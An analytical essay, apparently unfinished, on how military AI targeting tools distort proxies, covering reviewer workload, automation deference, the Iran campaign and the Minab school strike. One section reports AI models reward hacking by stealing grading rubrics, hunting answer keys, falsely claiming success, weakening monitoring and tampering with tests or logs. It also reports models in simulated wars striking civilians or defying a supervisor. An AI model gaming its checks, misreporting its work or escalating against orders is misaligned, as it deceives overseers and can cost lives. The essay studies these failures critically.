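Suppose that 100 vehicles a month stop at the address, a suspected weapons store. Forty carry weapons and 60 are making deliveries. An analyst who knows the street ignores 50 of the delivery vehicles without much thought, and wrongly ignores two of the vehicles carrying weapons. She passes on 48 vehicles, of which 38 carry weapons, so the force records that its criterion is right 79 per cent of the time. A program then takes over her job and applies the same written rule in the same street. It flags all 100 vehicles and is right 40 per cent of the time.

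The 79 per cent figure measured the rule and the analyst together. As in extremal Goodhart, a proxy that used to work stops working, but here conditions in the street have not changed. The proxy fails because the force, in removing the analyst, unknowingly removed part of the criterion.

Better software can recover some of the analyst's judgment. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how military decision-support systems have moved from decision trees in the 1970s towards software that learns patterns from data. Such a program could learn that bread vans are harmless if its training data included the vehicles the analyst had ignored. If the force recorded only the vehicles she forwarded, the program cannot learn from the ones she ignored.

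*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* describes an anti-tank weapon that identifies armoured vehicles by radar and may also attack heavy construction machinery. The article argues that this is predictable, so the commander has to decide whether to use the weapon where such machinery is working. A gunner looking through a sight could spare a bulldozer at the last moment, but with an autonomous weapon somebody has to consider that possibility beforehand.

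People can also apply a criterion literally. When the battalion commander in the Netzarim corridor made no exceptions for anyone who crossed the line, he was telling his soldiers to apply the rule as a program would.

Software can also present people with cases they would otherwise never have had to judge. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Project Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died. A third, Barakat, lost his right arm, and he later told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

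The software correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander had to decide in the middle of a raid whether it was a threat.

### One mistake, a thousand times

Suppose that in one season drones film 1,000 farmers digging out their irrigation channels at night. If a different analyst judges each farmer, and each analyst has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking the farmer for a man laying a mine, the analysts will misjudge about 50. If one program judges all 1,000, and there is a 5 per cent chance that its rule wrongly treats digging at night as laying a mine, the expected number of mistakes is still 50, but the program will misjudge either all of the farmers or none of them.

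A second opinion reduces errors much more for the analysts than for the program. If two analysts must agree before a strike and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about one farmer in 400, which is two or three in the season. Running the program a second time produces the same answer.

Human errors are never fully independent, so they differ from machine errors in this respect by degree. Analysts share training, briefings and sometimes assumptions. Under Obama, for example, officials reportedly counted unknown men of military age as combatants.

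A repeated mistake is also easier to find and correct. Someone who checks 20 of the farmers a faulty program has judged will find 20 errors, and one change to the rule will protect the rest. The same check on the analysts' judgments will find one error on average, and correcting that analyst does little about the other errors. This helps only if somebody checks the judgments before the strikes or finds out afterwards who died.

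### Less time for each target

The third problem is a matter of division:

minutes per target = reviewers × hours each works × 60 ÷ number of targets.

Twenty reviewers who each work ten hours a day have 12,000 minutes between them. They can spend two hours on each target if there are 100 a day, half an hour if there are 400, and 12 minutes if there are 1,000.

Suppose a proper check takes 30 minutes and catches 80 per cent of mistakes, and 10 per cent of the names on a list are wrong, whatever the list's length.

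| Targets on the list | Mistakes on the list | Targets properly checked | Mistakes caught | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40 | 400 | 32 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 400 | 32 | 68 |

The list is two and a half times as long, and more than eight times as many mistakes get through. In the earlier examples, longer lists were worse because a lower threshold let in weaker candidates. Here the quality of the list is constant, and the extra mistakes come from the shortage of reviewers. A force that lowers its threshold without adding reviewers will have both problems.

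At the 20 seconds per target that one officer described for Lavender, this team could check 36,000 names in a day. But *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong.

The best reply is that software also saves reviewers time. Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the Pentagon's Project Maven, combines many data feeds on a single map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the system can speed up targeting decisions without loss of rigour. It quotes Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, as saying that analysts used to spend about 3 per cent of their time analysing data and 97 per cent assembling it.

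Cukor's figure can be compared with the best-known measure of the system's efficiency. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps did targeting work that had required 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If each of the 2,000 worked ten hours a day and spent 3 per cent of that time on analysis, together they did 600 hours of analysis a day. Working the same hours, the 20 can do at most 200, even if the software gathers all the data. Each person has far more time to think, but the team as a whole has a third as much for the same output. If output then rises tenfold, the analysis behind each target falls to a thirtieth of its 2003 level.

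This comparison is rough, because Cukor was speaking loosely and many of the 2,000 were surely not analysts. The corps's results also came from exercises, where a wrong target kills nobody, and the comparison covers staff and output but not how often either team was wrong.

### The pace of the Iran campaign

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was the first large test of these tools. CSIS says that Maven Smart System helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. A girls' school in Minab was hit that day. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article that cites Reuters, says that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

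US Central Command, which ran the campaign, published running totals. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) gives about 6,000 targets, and its sheet for the first 29 days gives more than 11,000. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, later gave a total of 13,000 in 38 days, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Subtracting one total from the next shows how the pace changed:

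| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2–13 | 5,000 | about 420 |
| Days 14–29 | 5,000 | about 310 |
| Days 30–38 | 2,000 | about 220 |

The first-day figure that people quote is a poor guide to how long anyone spent on each target. Planners had probably prepared much of that list in the weeks or months before the war, so the checking need not have happened in a day. The later rates are a better guide to what the staff could handle while fighting. The imaginary team of 20 would have had about half an hour per target in the second week and nearly an hour by the end. Central Command must have had more people than that, but it has not published how many reviewed targets or how long they took. The pace alone therefore doesn't show that the review was careless.

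Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote during the campaign that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, and that AI could turn work that took hours or days "into seconds". Both statements can be true, but critics question what the human still contributes. The *Civilian Stop Rule* article argues that a person who sees only a final recommendation, can't inspect the data behind it and has seconds to decide is not exercising independent judgment. Former officials told O'Connor (2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*) that the systems had largely performed as programmed and that the humans behind them might be unable to keep up.

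The number of targets struck is also a count for the whole campaign. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was continuing to attack American forces in the region and the few oil tankers still using the Strait of Hormuz.

### Somalia before and after Maven

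An older campaign allows a comparison over time. Maven's software reached the American special forces base at Baledogle, in Somalia, in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before that date and the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, and the third row here is calculated from them:

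| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the extra strikes, and about 19 from the higher rate per strike.

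The higher rate is the weaker finding because the counts are small. One in 7 of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in 5 of 153 is about 31. Even if the danger to civilians had not changed, chance would produce a gap that wide about one time in four.

The figures also can't be used to isolate Maven's effect, because the targeting rules had already changed. In March 2017, nine months before the software arrived, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of "active hostilities". During most of Obama's time in office, US forces could target suspected al-Shabaab members only if they judged them a threat to the United States. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* reports that the new directive let them kill anyone they deemed a member, with less coordination between agencies beforehand. Lower-level commanders could now approve strikes, which had previously required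 near certainty that no civilians would be harmed.

Looser rules would likely produce more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike with or without AI. The "before" period also includes those nine months under the new rules, which makes the comparison even less clear. Isolating Maven's effect would require comparing strikes that used it with strikes that didn't, under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi acknowledges this and concludes that there is no evidence the software reduced harm. The same data provide no good evidence that it increased harm either. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war.

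The US military's count is far lower. The Intercept (2020) reported that Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia, a woman and a child killed on 1 April 2018. The command's internal documents for the first half of 2019 list seven reports of attacks that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians, and it accepted none of the reports.

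### Do reviewers defer to the machine?

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may just agree with the software. Kahn and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on this with military participants, testing 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022.

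Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds they judged ten aircraft, with either 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, which the survey attributed to either an AI or a human analyst. It described that source as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep their first answer or change it.

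The main results come from the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the advice against the picture:

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all AI-advised rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of all AI-advised rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

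The third row is the most useful for targeting because it covers only the rounds in which the AI was wrong. It also adjusts for age, sex, skill at the task and background in AI. Cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public did, though the cadets' figure is based on only 20 such mistakes.

The last row probably overstates how often both groups distrusted good advice. The cadets' percentages are shares of 516 rounds, close to the total number of easier rounds in which they received AI advice (5 rounds × 236 cadets × 4/9, or about 524). So the row seems to include rounds in which a cadet already had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

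Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the source as extensively tested, and whether the source was human or AI made little difference. Giving more weight to a tested source is sensible as long as the description is true. An officer who hears that a sample of Lavender's names proved 90 per cent accurate may likewise become less cautious about names the sample did not cover.

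Kahn and colleagues conclude that training can reduce deference to machines, but they call their findings limited. The cadets took one test of about 12 minutes for course credit, and the advice was wrong half the time, which gives people a reason to be wary. Earlier research cited in the paper found that people make more errors of deference when automation is consistently accurate, so a reviewer who has approved several hundred correct targets may be worse at spotting the next bad one. Kahn and colleagues add that a force might instruct staff in its procedures to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, in which case the reviewer's own caution would matter less.

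### Eight hours over Kabul

Reviewers can also be wrong when they have hours to spend on a single target. On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. Three days later, American drones followed a white Toyota Corolla around the city for about eight hours because intelligence had warned of another attack and of a car like this one.

The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. He gave colleagues lifts, stopped at the office and loaded containers of water to take home to his family. The people watching thought the containers held explosives. When he pulled into his courtyard, a missile killed him and nine relatives, seven of them children.

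General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous". After The New York Times reconstructed Ahmadi's day, the Pentagon admitted that it had killed civilians by mistake. An Air Force inspector general found no violation of the law of war and blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns.

The watchers in Kabul had eight hours, 40 times the 12 minutes that the imaginary team had for each of its 1,000 targets. The extra time did not help, because they expected a bomber and every stop and container fitted that expectation. Human judgment corrected a crude rule's mistakes about delivery vans in the weapons store example, but in Kabul it led the watchers to treat a delivery of water as evidence of a bomber. A program that flagged white Corollas would have done no better, since the car is very common there. Still, the case counts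 against the idea that slower human review would remove most mistakes, because extra time helps only if reviewers use it to look for evidence that could prove them wrong.

### The case for the machine

Software would not share the Kabul watchers' fear of a second bombing. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe the promise of AI partly as the ability to process more information than a commander can, without needing sleep or giving way to stress. They point out that large staffs with rigorous procedures still bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015.

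People have sometimes rejected a machine's correct output. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Without a machine, surveillance imagery often would not get careful human attention either. According to CSIS, some drones filmed around the clock during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and nobody watched the footage. In 2022, an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its pictures. A program that processes all of this badly may still find a school that people would have missed, if someone has told it to look for schools.

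*Bombs, Bots* argues on legal grounds that machines can recognise a surrender, against critics who say they cannot because they cannot read intentions. According to the article, the law does not require soldiers to read minds. It protects a fighter who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, which he can do by laying down his weapon and raising his hands, or by waving a white flag. The article says machines can recognise those signs reliably, and some existing weapons already do. This supports applying the criteria literally, because a program that stops at raised hands does so every time, even when a human gunner might be angry over a friend's death.

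The argument is weaker for someone too badly wounded to make any sign. The law also protects a person who "should be recognized" as unable to defend himself, and according to the article, what an attacker should recognise depends on what he can see. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear a man screaming and has to spare him if he is plainly helpless, while the law expects less of a pilot or a distant gunner. On that reasoning, a force that sends a drone into the trench instead of the infantryman could fully comply with the rule and still kill wounded men he would have had to spare.

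## Could a targeting system game its own specification?

A drone that kills a wounded man because he cannot raise his hands is following its rule. To game the rule, it would have to reach a high score in a way its makers did not intend, as the boat in the racing game did. A machine can do this only if it compares possible actions, someone scores those actions on a proxy in training or in use, and the actions can change the score. If any of these conditions is missing, the people around the machine may still be gaming, as the Colombian commanders were, but the machine is not.

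### Classifiers, retraining and agents

A fixed classifier, such as a program that labels vehicles in drone video, does not meet these conditions. It receives an image and returns a label and a confidence score. It doesn't compare possible actions, and its label can't change the image.

Training is different because an algorithm searches for the program settings that best match the labelled examples, and it can settle on a shortcut. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gives the example of programs trained to find pneumonia in chest scans. They had learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Rogero counts this as reward hacking, the usual name for specification gaming by systems trained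 on a score, though the term fits loosely because the programs could not alter the scans or the labels. If most of the confirmed fighters in a targeting classifier's training data came from one neighbourhood, the classifier could learn a similar shortcut and flag people for being from that neighbourhood.

Retraining on feedback gives software a way to affect its own score. Suppose a program chooses which target packages, the files of evidence behind a proposed strike, to send to officers. Its developers retrain it to send more packages that officers approve. Some candidates have thick files with conflicting reports. Of these candidates, 80 per cent are fighters, but the conflicts make officers hesitate, and they approve only 60 per cent. Other candidates have thin files that raise no doubts. Only 40 per cent of them are fighters, but officers approve 90 per cent. Within each group, officers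 approve fighters and civilians at the same rate.

| | Half thick files, half thin | Thin files only |
|---|---|---|
| Packages sent | 100 | 100 |
| Packages approved | 75 | 90 |
| Fighters among those approved | 42 | 36 |
| Civilians among those approved | 33 | 54 |

In this invented example, retraining pushes the program towards thin files because they get more approvals. A commander who took the approval rate as a measure of accuracy would think the program was improving.

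A language-model agent comes closest to meeting all the conditions. It is a language model that uses tools to plan steps, carry them out, check the results and try again until it reaches its goal. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) describes how one might work on a battlefield. If its confidence in a target were too low, it could direct another sensor at it or switch to a different analysis. If it had a record of tree shade changing the colour of a vehicle, it could go ahead at a lower confidence. It would also determine when to consult a human, and even if programmers had written a rule for that, the model would interpret the rule.

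Such an agent searches over actions and can influence the evidence behind its own confidence figure. The score it pursues could come from its earlier training or from its orders. Suppose an order requires packages with two sources each. The agent could cite an intercepted phone call and a report that only summarises the same call. This would satisfy the wording but add no evidence. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem. An evaluator can give the same score to very different behaviour, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument, and training then favours whichever is easier to produce. In the most direct cases the paper lists, agents rewrite the tests or tamper with the logs that people use to check them.

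### The drone that "killed" its operator

In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator giving final approval. Verdict's *Claim that drone chose to kill its operator denied* quotes him as saying that the operator sometimes refused permission, "but it got its points by killing that threat", so the drone "killed the operator". In the rest of his account, reported in PolitiFact's *US Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation*, the drone was trained not to kill the operator and began destroying the operator's communication tower instead.

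No such simulation took place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reproduces a notice that the society added to its website on 2 June, in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. He also told the society that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated", according to an update in TWZ's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test*.

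The story probably still circulates as evidence because an officer whose job was testing AI told it in the past tense, with details, and people then shared it on social media, where a screenshot can spread without the later correction. The correction also did not reject the central idea, since Hamilton said the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that this was "a plausible outcome".

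The story is plausible only if the designers would reward the drone for destroying missile sites without penalizing it for killing the operator. They would also have to include the operator in the simulation as something a weapon could hit, which they would have little reason to do if they were teaching a drone to find missile sites. The story illustrates a badly written reward well, but it is not evidence about how any machine has behaved.

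Other widely available examples are also hypothetical. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025), written for the youth organisation Encode Justice, describes a scenario in which a weapon tasked with reducing the sound of gunfire attacks building sites and firework displays. In another, a surveillance system raises false alarms so that nobody shuts it down for underperforming. The paper reports no tests.

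### What researchers have measured

Researchers have measured reward hacking in current general-purpose models many times. Rogero's review, published in September 2026, collects results from the AI evaluators METR and Transluce, the coding-software company Cursor, and the AI developer Anthropic, among others:

| Tester and setting | Behaviour | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| METR: Claude Opus 4.6, early version of a software benchmark | Attempts to reward hack, including by stealing the grading rubric | about 80% of attempts |
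| Cursor: Claude Opus 4.8 Max, software benchmark | Retrieving a known solution instead of deriving one | 63% of successful solutions |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.6, web-search benchmark | Identifying the benchmark and looking for its answer key | 2 successes, 16 failed attempts |
| Transluce: transcripts of real coding sessions | Severe cases of false claims of success or weakened monitoring | nearly 2% of transcripts |

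These figures can't be compared, because each tester counted something different. But they show that the behaviour is common in some settings and also occurs outside tests.

Telling a model not to cheat doesn't reliably stop it. In a METR experiment from June 2025, a model reward hacked in 80 per cent of attempts at a task, and the rate was the same when the testers added "Please do not cheat". The rate was 95 per cent when they asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. It was 70 per cent when they told the model not to reward hack, and also when they said that the work would help Alzheimer's research. Every rate is a multiple of five, so there may have been as few as 20 attempts for each wording. If so, the difference between 70 and 80 per cent is two attempts, and none of the instructions clearly helped.

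Nearly all of these results come from coding and similar computer tasks, and the rates do not transfer directly to targeting. In coding, automatic tests score the work within seconds, and the agent can often read or edit the files that contain them. Developers also train models heavily on such tasks. A target package has no automatic test, and no one may ever learn the truth about the person in it. A rate of 80 per cent on a software benchmark therefore does not show how often an agent would pad a package with weak evidence.

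The conditions that encourage cheating may carry over to targeting better than the rates of cheating do. Rogero reports that models which do not reward hack on standard tasks may start when the tasks get harder, and may cheat more severely when they are stuck. An order for 100 packages when the evidence supports only 40 would be a task with no honest solution. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and several other organisations, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking. Two of the studies in the review found that more capable models generally cheat more, with exceptions for one company's models in each, but another found that they cheat less.

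### Language models in simulated wars

Several research groups have had language models make decisions in simulated wars, and many build on a 2024 wargame by Rivera and colleagues. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises that wargame, in which models played eight nations through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. None of the models de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and some escalated suddenly, even to nuclear weapons.

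*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted that design to study targeting. In each 14-turn air war, one model played all six nations, and each nation could take three actions per turn from a menu of 30. Fifteen of those actions were strikes, five each on military targets, on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Three models each played 30 wars, ten in each of three regions.

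| Model | Wars with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per war | Dual-use strikes per war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

A war contained up to 252 actions. Choosing all of them at random from the menu would have produced 42 civilian strikes, so even Llama 3.1 mostly avoided civilian targets. Drinkall used past attacks to assign each civilian and dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, and the average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

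Drinkall acknowledges that the models may have been more aggressive because half the options on the menu were strikes. The study also has no human players for comparison, and all three models are now well behind the best available. Nobody rewarded the models for winning, so the strikes on civilian targets were bad choices rather than specification gaming.

GPT-4o looks much safer when a request is openly unlawful. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o refused more than 98 per cent of 322 prompts that sought violations of the law of war. This result is closer to Drinkall's than it seems, because GPT-4o chose civilian targets in only about 0.6 per cent of its possible actions in Drinkall's simulated wars. That small rate adds up over the many actions possible in a war.

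Newer models still make legal mistakes. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945 and checked their plans against the law of war. Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 92 per cent of cases, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85 per cent. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied in 31 to 38.5 per cent, and compressing them further to save memory cut this to between 7.5 and 14.5 per cent. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of all violations, attacks on protected sites 27 per cent and indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19 per cent.

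Li and colleagues found that models which identified more of the legal limits in a scenario broke fewer of them. They conclude that most violations came from overlooking a rule, which is closer to literal application than to gaming. A weakness of the scoring is that the three language models that judged the responses, using checklists written by military law experts, were also among the nine being tested.

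#### Pressure to win

None of these studies compared how often a model chose civilian targets with and without pressure to win. The nearest evidence is about nuclear weapons. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises, nine open-ended and 12 with a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games (one of six, if its game against itself counts twice) and in all eight of its games with a deadline. It won none of its open-ended games against other models and six of the eight with a deadline.

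The deadlines were part of the scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the rest of the story. Even under pressure, GPT-5.2 described one of its nuclear attacks as "strictly limited to military targets", but a model's description of a strike is a poor proxy for what the strike would do.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which tested eight leading models on expert-written scenarios, points the other way. The models almost never used nuclear weapons, though they often threatened to. Which country they played affected their answers more than sentences urging a strike did. One likely reason for the difference from Payne's results is that those models faced an opponent that kept escalating over many turns.

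*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes contrary to a supervisor's commands. These simulations come closer to Hamilton's story, but the models did not attack the supervisor.

### What is known about military systems

Armed forces already use language models in war, but little is publicly known about what the models do. Drinkall's 2025 list of American contracts marks the use of language models in Maven Smart System as "inferred". The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Maven had been running Anthropic's Claude during the campaign against Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike on the school in Minab. Also in June 2026, Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında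 Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* reported that a senior Pentagon official had said the military used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, in attacks on Iran.

A model that summarises intercepted messages for an analyst has little room to game its specification, while an agent that gathers evidence and assembles the package has a good deal of room. The phrase "used in the attacks" could describe either. Davidovic notes that there is no public evidence of a language-model agent at the core of Lattice, a battle-management system from the defence company Anduril. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for developing agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

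Agents of that kind could search over actions and influence the evidence. Whether they also had a score to raise would depend on how their developers trained and judged them. Steven Feldstein, the former US official, told O'Connor that the military uses its targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. If developers rewarded an agent for the number of targets it generated, the agent could game that proxy.

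No public record shows a deployed targeting system gaming its specification. That is weak evidence that none has, because armed forces have not disclosed what tasks their language models perform, what feedback the models learn from, whether the models can change the files officers use to judge them, or whether anyone has tested them for reward hacking. Researchers caught coding agents cheating after reading the agents' written reasoning and checking how they had reached their answers. Outsiders have no such records of how a target package was produced.

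## Which failures does the classification explain badly?

Better records would settle some of these cases but wouldn't fix every problem with the classification. The classification assumes that a force has a fixed goal, and that the proxy stops tracking the goal because someone selects or acts on the proxy. But sometimes leaders change the goal, or a mistake happens without any pressure on the proxy. The four effects can also look alike when nobody knows who the dead were, and two researchers who agree on every fact may still label a case differently.

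### When leaders accept the deaths

Critics of algorithmic warfare object that blaming a failed measure can hide a deliberate decision. If a government decides to accept more civilian deaths and more civilians then die, no proxy has failed. Saying that the criterion "drifted" gives the people who made the decision an excuse, because it implies that nobody is to blame.

In *Kill Chain*, a March 2026 Artificial Bureaucracy essay about the American strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, Kevin Baker objects to the phrase "AI error" because it implies that a better algorithm would have prevented the deaths. He argues that people decided to start the war, to shorten the time between detecting a target and attacking it, and to treat deliberation as delay, and that calling the result an AI problem gives those decisions "a place to hide". The phrase "Goodhart effect" could also obscure those decisions.

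In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), the law professor Rebecca Crootof points to the Pentagon's decision under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to scrap its policies for reducing civilian harm and eliminate the posts created to carry them out. The Pentagon had published its plan in August 2022 and then hired about 166 people to implement it. Crootof also cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that found misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. Criteria for recognising targets can therefore explain at most about half of those incidents. In many of the others, the force presumably hit what it meant to hit.

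The objection is stronger in Gaza. The officers who described Lavender said the army had decided early in the war that it could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians with each junior militant. The army says it assesses every strike separately. If the officers are right, the deaths of a militant's neighbours are no evidence that the score was inaccurate.

The best reply is that a changed goal and a failed proxy leave different traces. Suppose a force allows strikes that it expects to kill one civilian each, and its forecasts have so far been right. The table gives civilian deaths per strike in three invented futures:

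| | Written limit | Forecast | Found by audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaders raise the limit | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The proxy fails | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Both happen | 5 | 5 | 8 |

An auditor who saw only the last column could not tell the second row from the third. An auditor who also had the orders and forecasts could see that the leaders chose the deaths in the second row but did not expect those in the third. In the last row, the leaders chose four of the seven extra deaths and did not expect the other three.

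This works only if the leaders write their decisions down and somebody does the audit. The boundary in the Netzarim corridor appeared in no official order. A government can also close the office that does the audits, and then no audit will reveal results it didn't expect.

Explaining a failure by its mechanism doesn't clear anyone of blame either, because a commander who lowers a threshold knowing that this brings more mistakes has chosen to make more of them.

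### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible, which its government has not publicly accepted. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, between 170 and 264 pupils were there, most of them girls aged 7 to 12, and three missiles struck the compound. Later reports give the number as two. After the first missile, the principal reportedly moved children into a prayer room and phoned their parents. The second missile hit that room. Estimates of the death toll range from 156, including 120 children (O'Connor), to 182, including 168 children (Iranian state media).

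The school building was once part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval base, which was a lawful target. The New York Times (2026) used satellite images to show that a fence was built to separate the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. Air Force Times, citing Reuters, noted that the school also had its own website.

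The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, still coded the building as military when it passed the data to US Central Command, and officers there used that data to set the coordinates. The Times reported that these officers are responsible for checking the data they receive, but that such checks sometimes don't happen in the opening days of a war.

According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, an intelligence analyst recorded the change in 2019, but in a software tool not linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry. O'Connor writes that press reports blame "ignored warnings", among other things.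 That phrase is too strong for the 2019 note, which, according to the published accounts, never reached the commanders who could have acted on it.

Opinion on AI's role in the Iranian school strike has shifted. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that ordinary human error was likelier. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported much the same. In September, Bloomberg described the findings of the unreleased Pentagon review. Erfan (2026) summarises them in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, from a newsletter hostile to the administration. The headline overstates the case, because the investigators named three causes: outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm, and over-reliance on AI under time pressure. Central Command's civilian-harm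 team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official looked at the site before the strike. Some of the command's staff had expected Palantir's Maven Smart System to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target and flags inaccuracies that human reviewers missed. Erfan takes this as a sign that the software had a gap, and it did lack the feature. But Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. Whether the gap was Palantir's fault or the Pentagon's depends partly on what the Pentagon ordered, which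 neither has made public.

The full findings remain secret. A CNN report carried by Egypt Independent says investigators submitted them to Central Command in April. On 19 May the head of the command said the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In October DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) cited Bloomberg's report that senior officials meant to withhold the document until after the November elections. On 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released it.

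#### Do any of the four labels fit?

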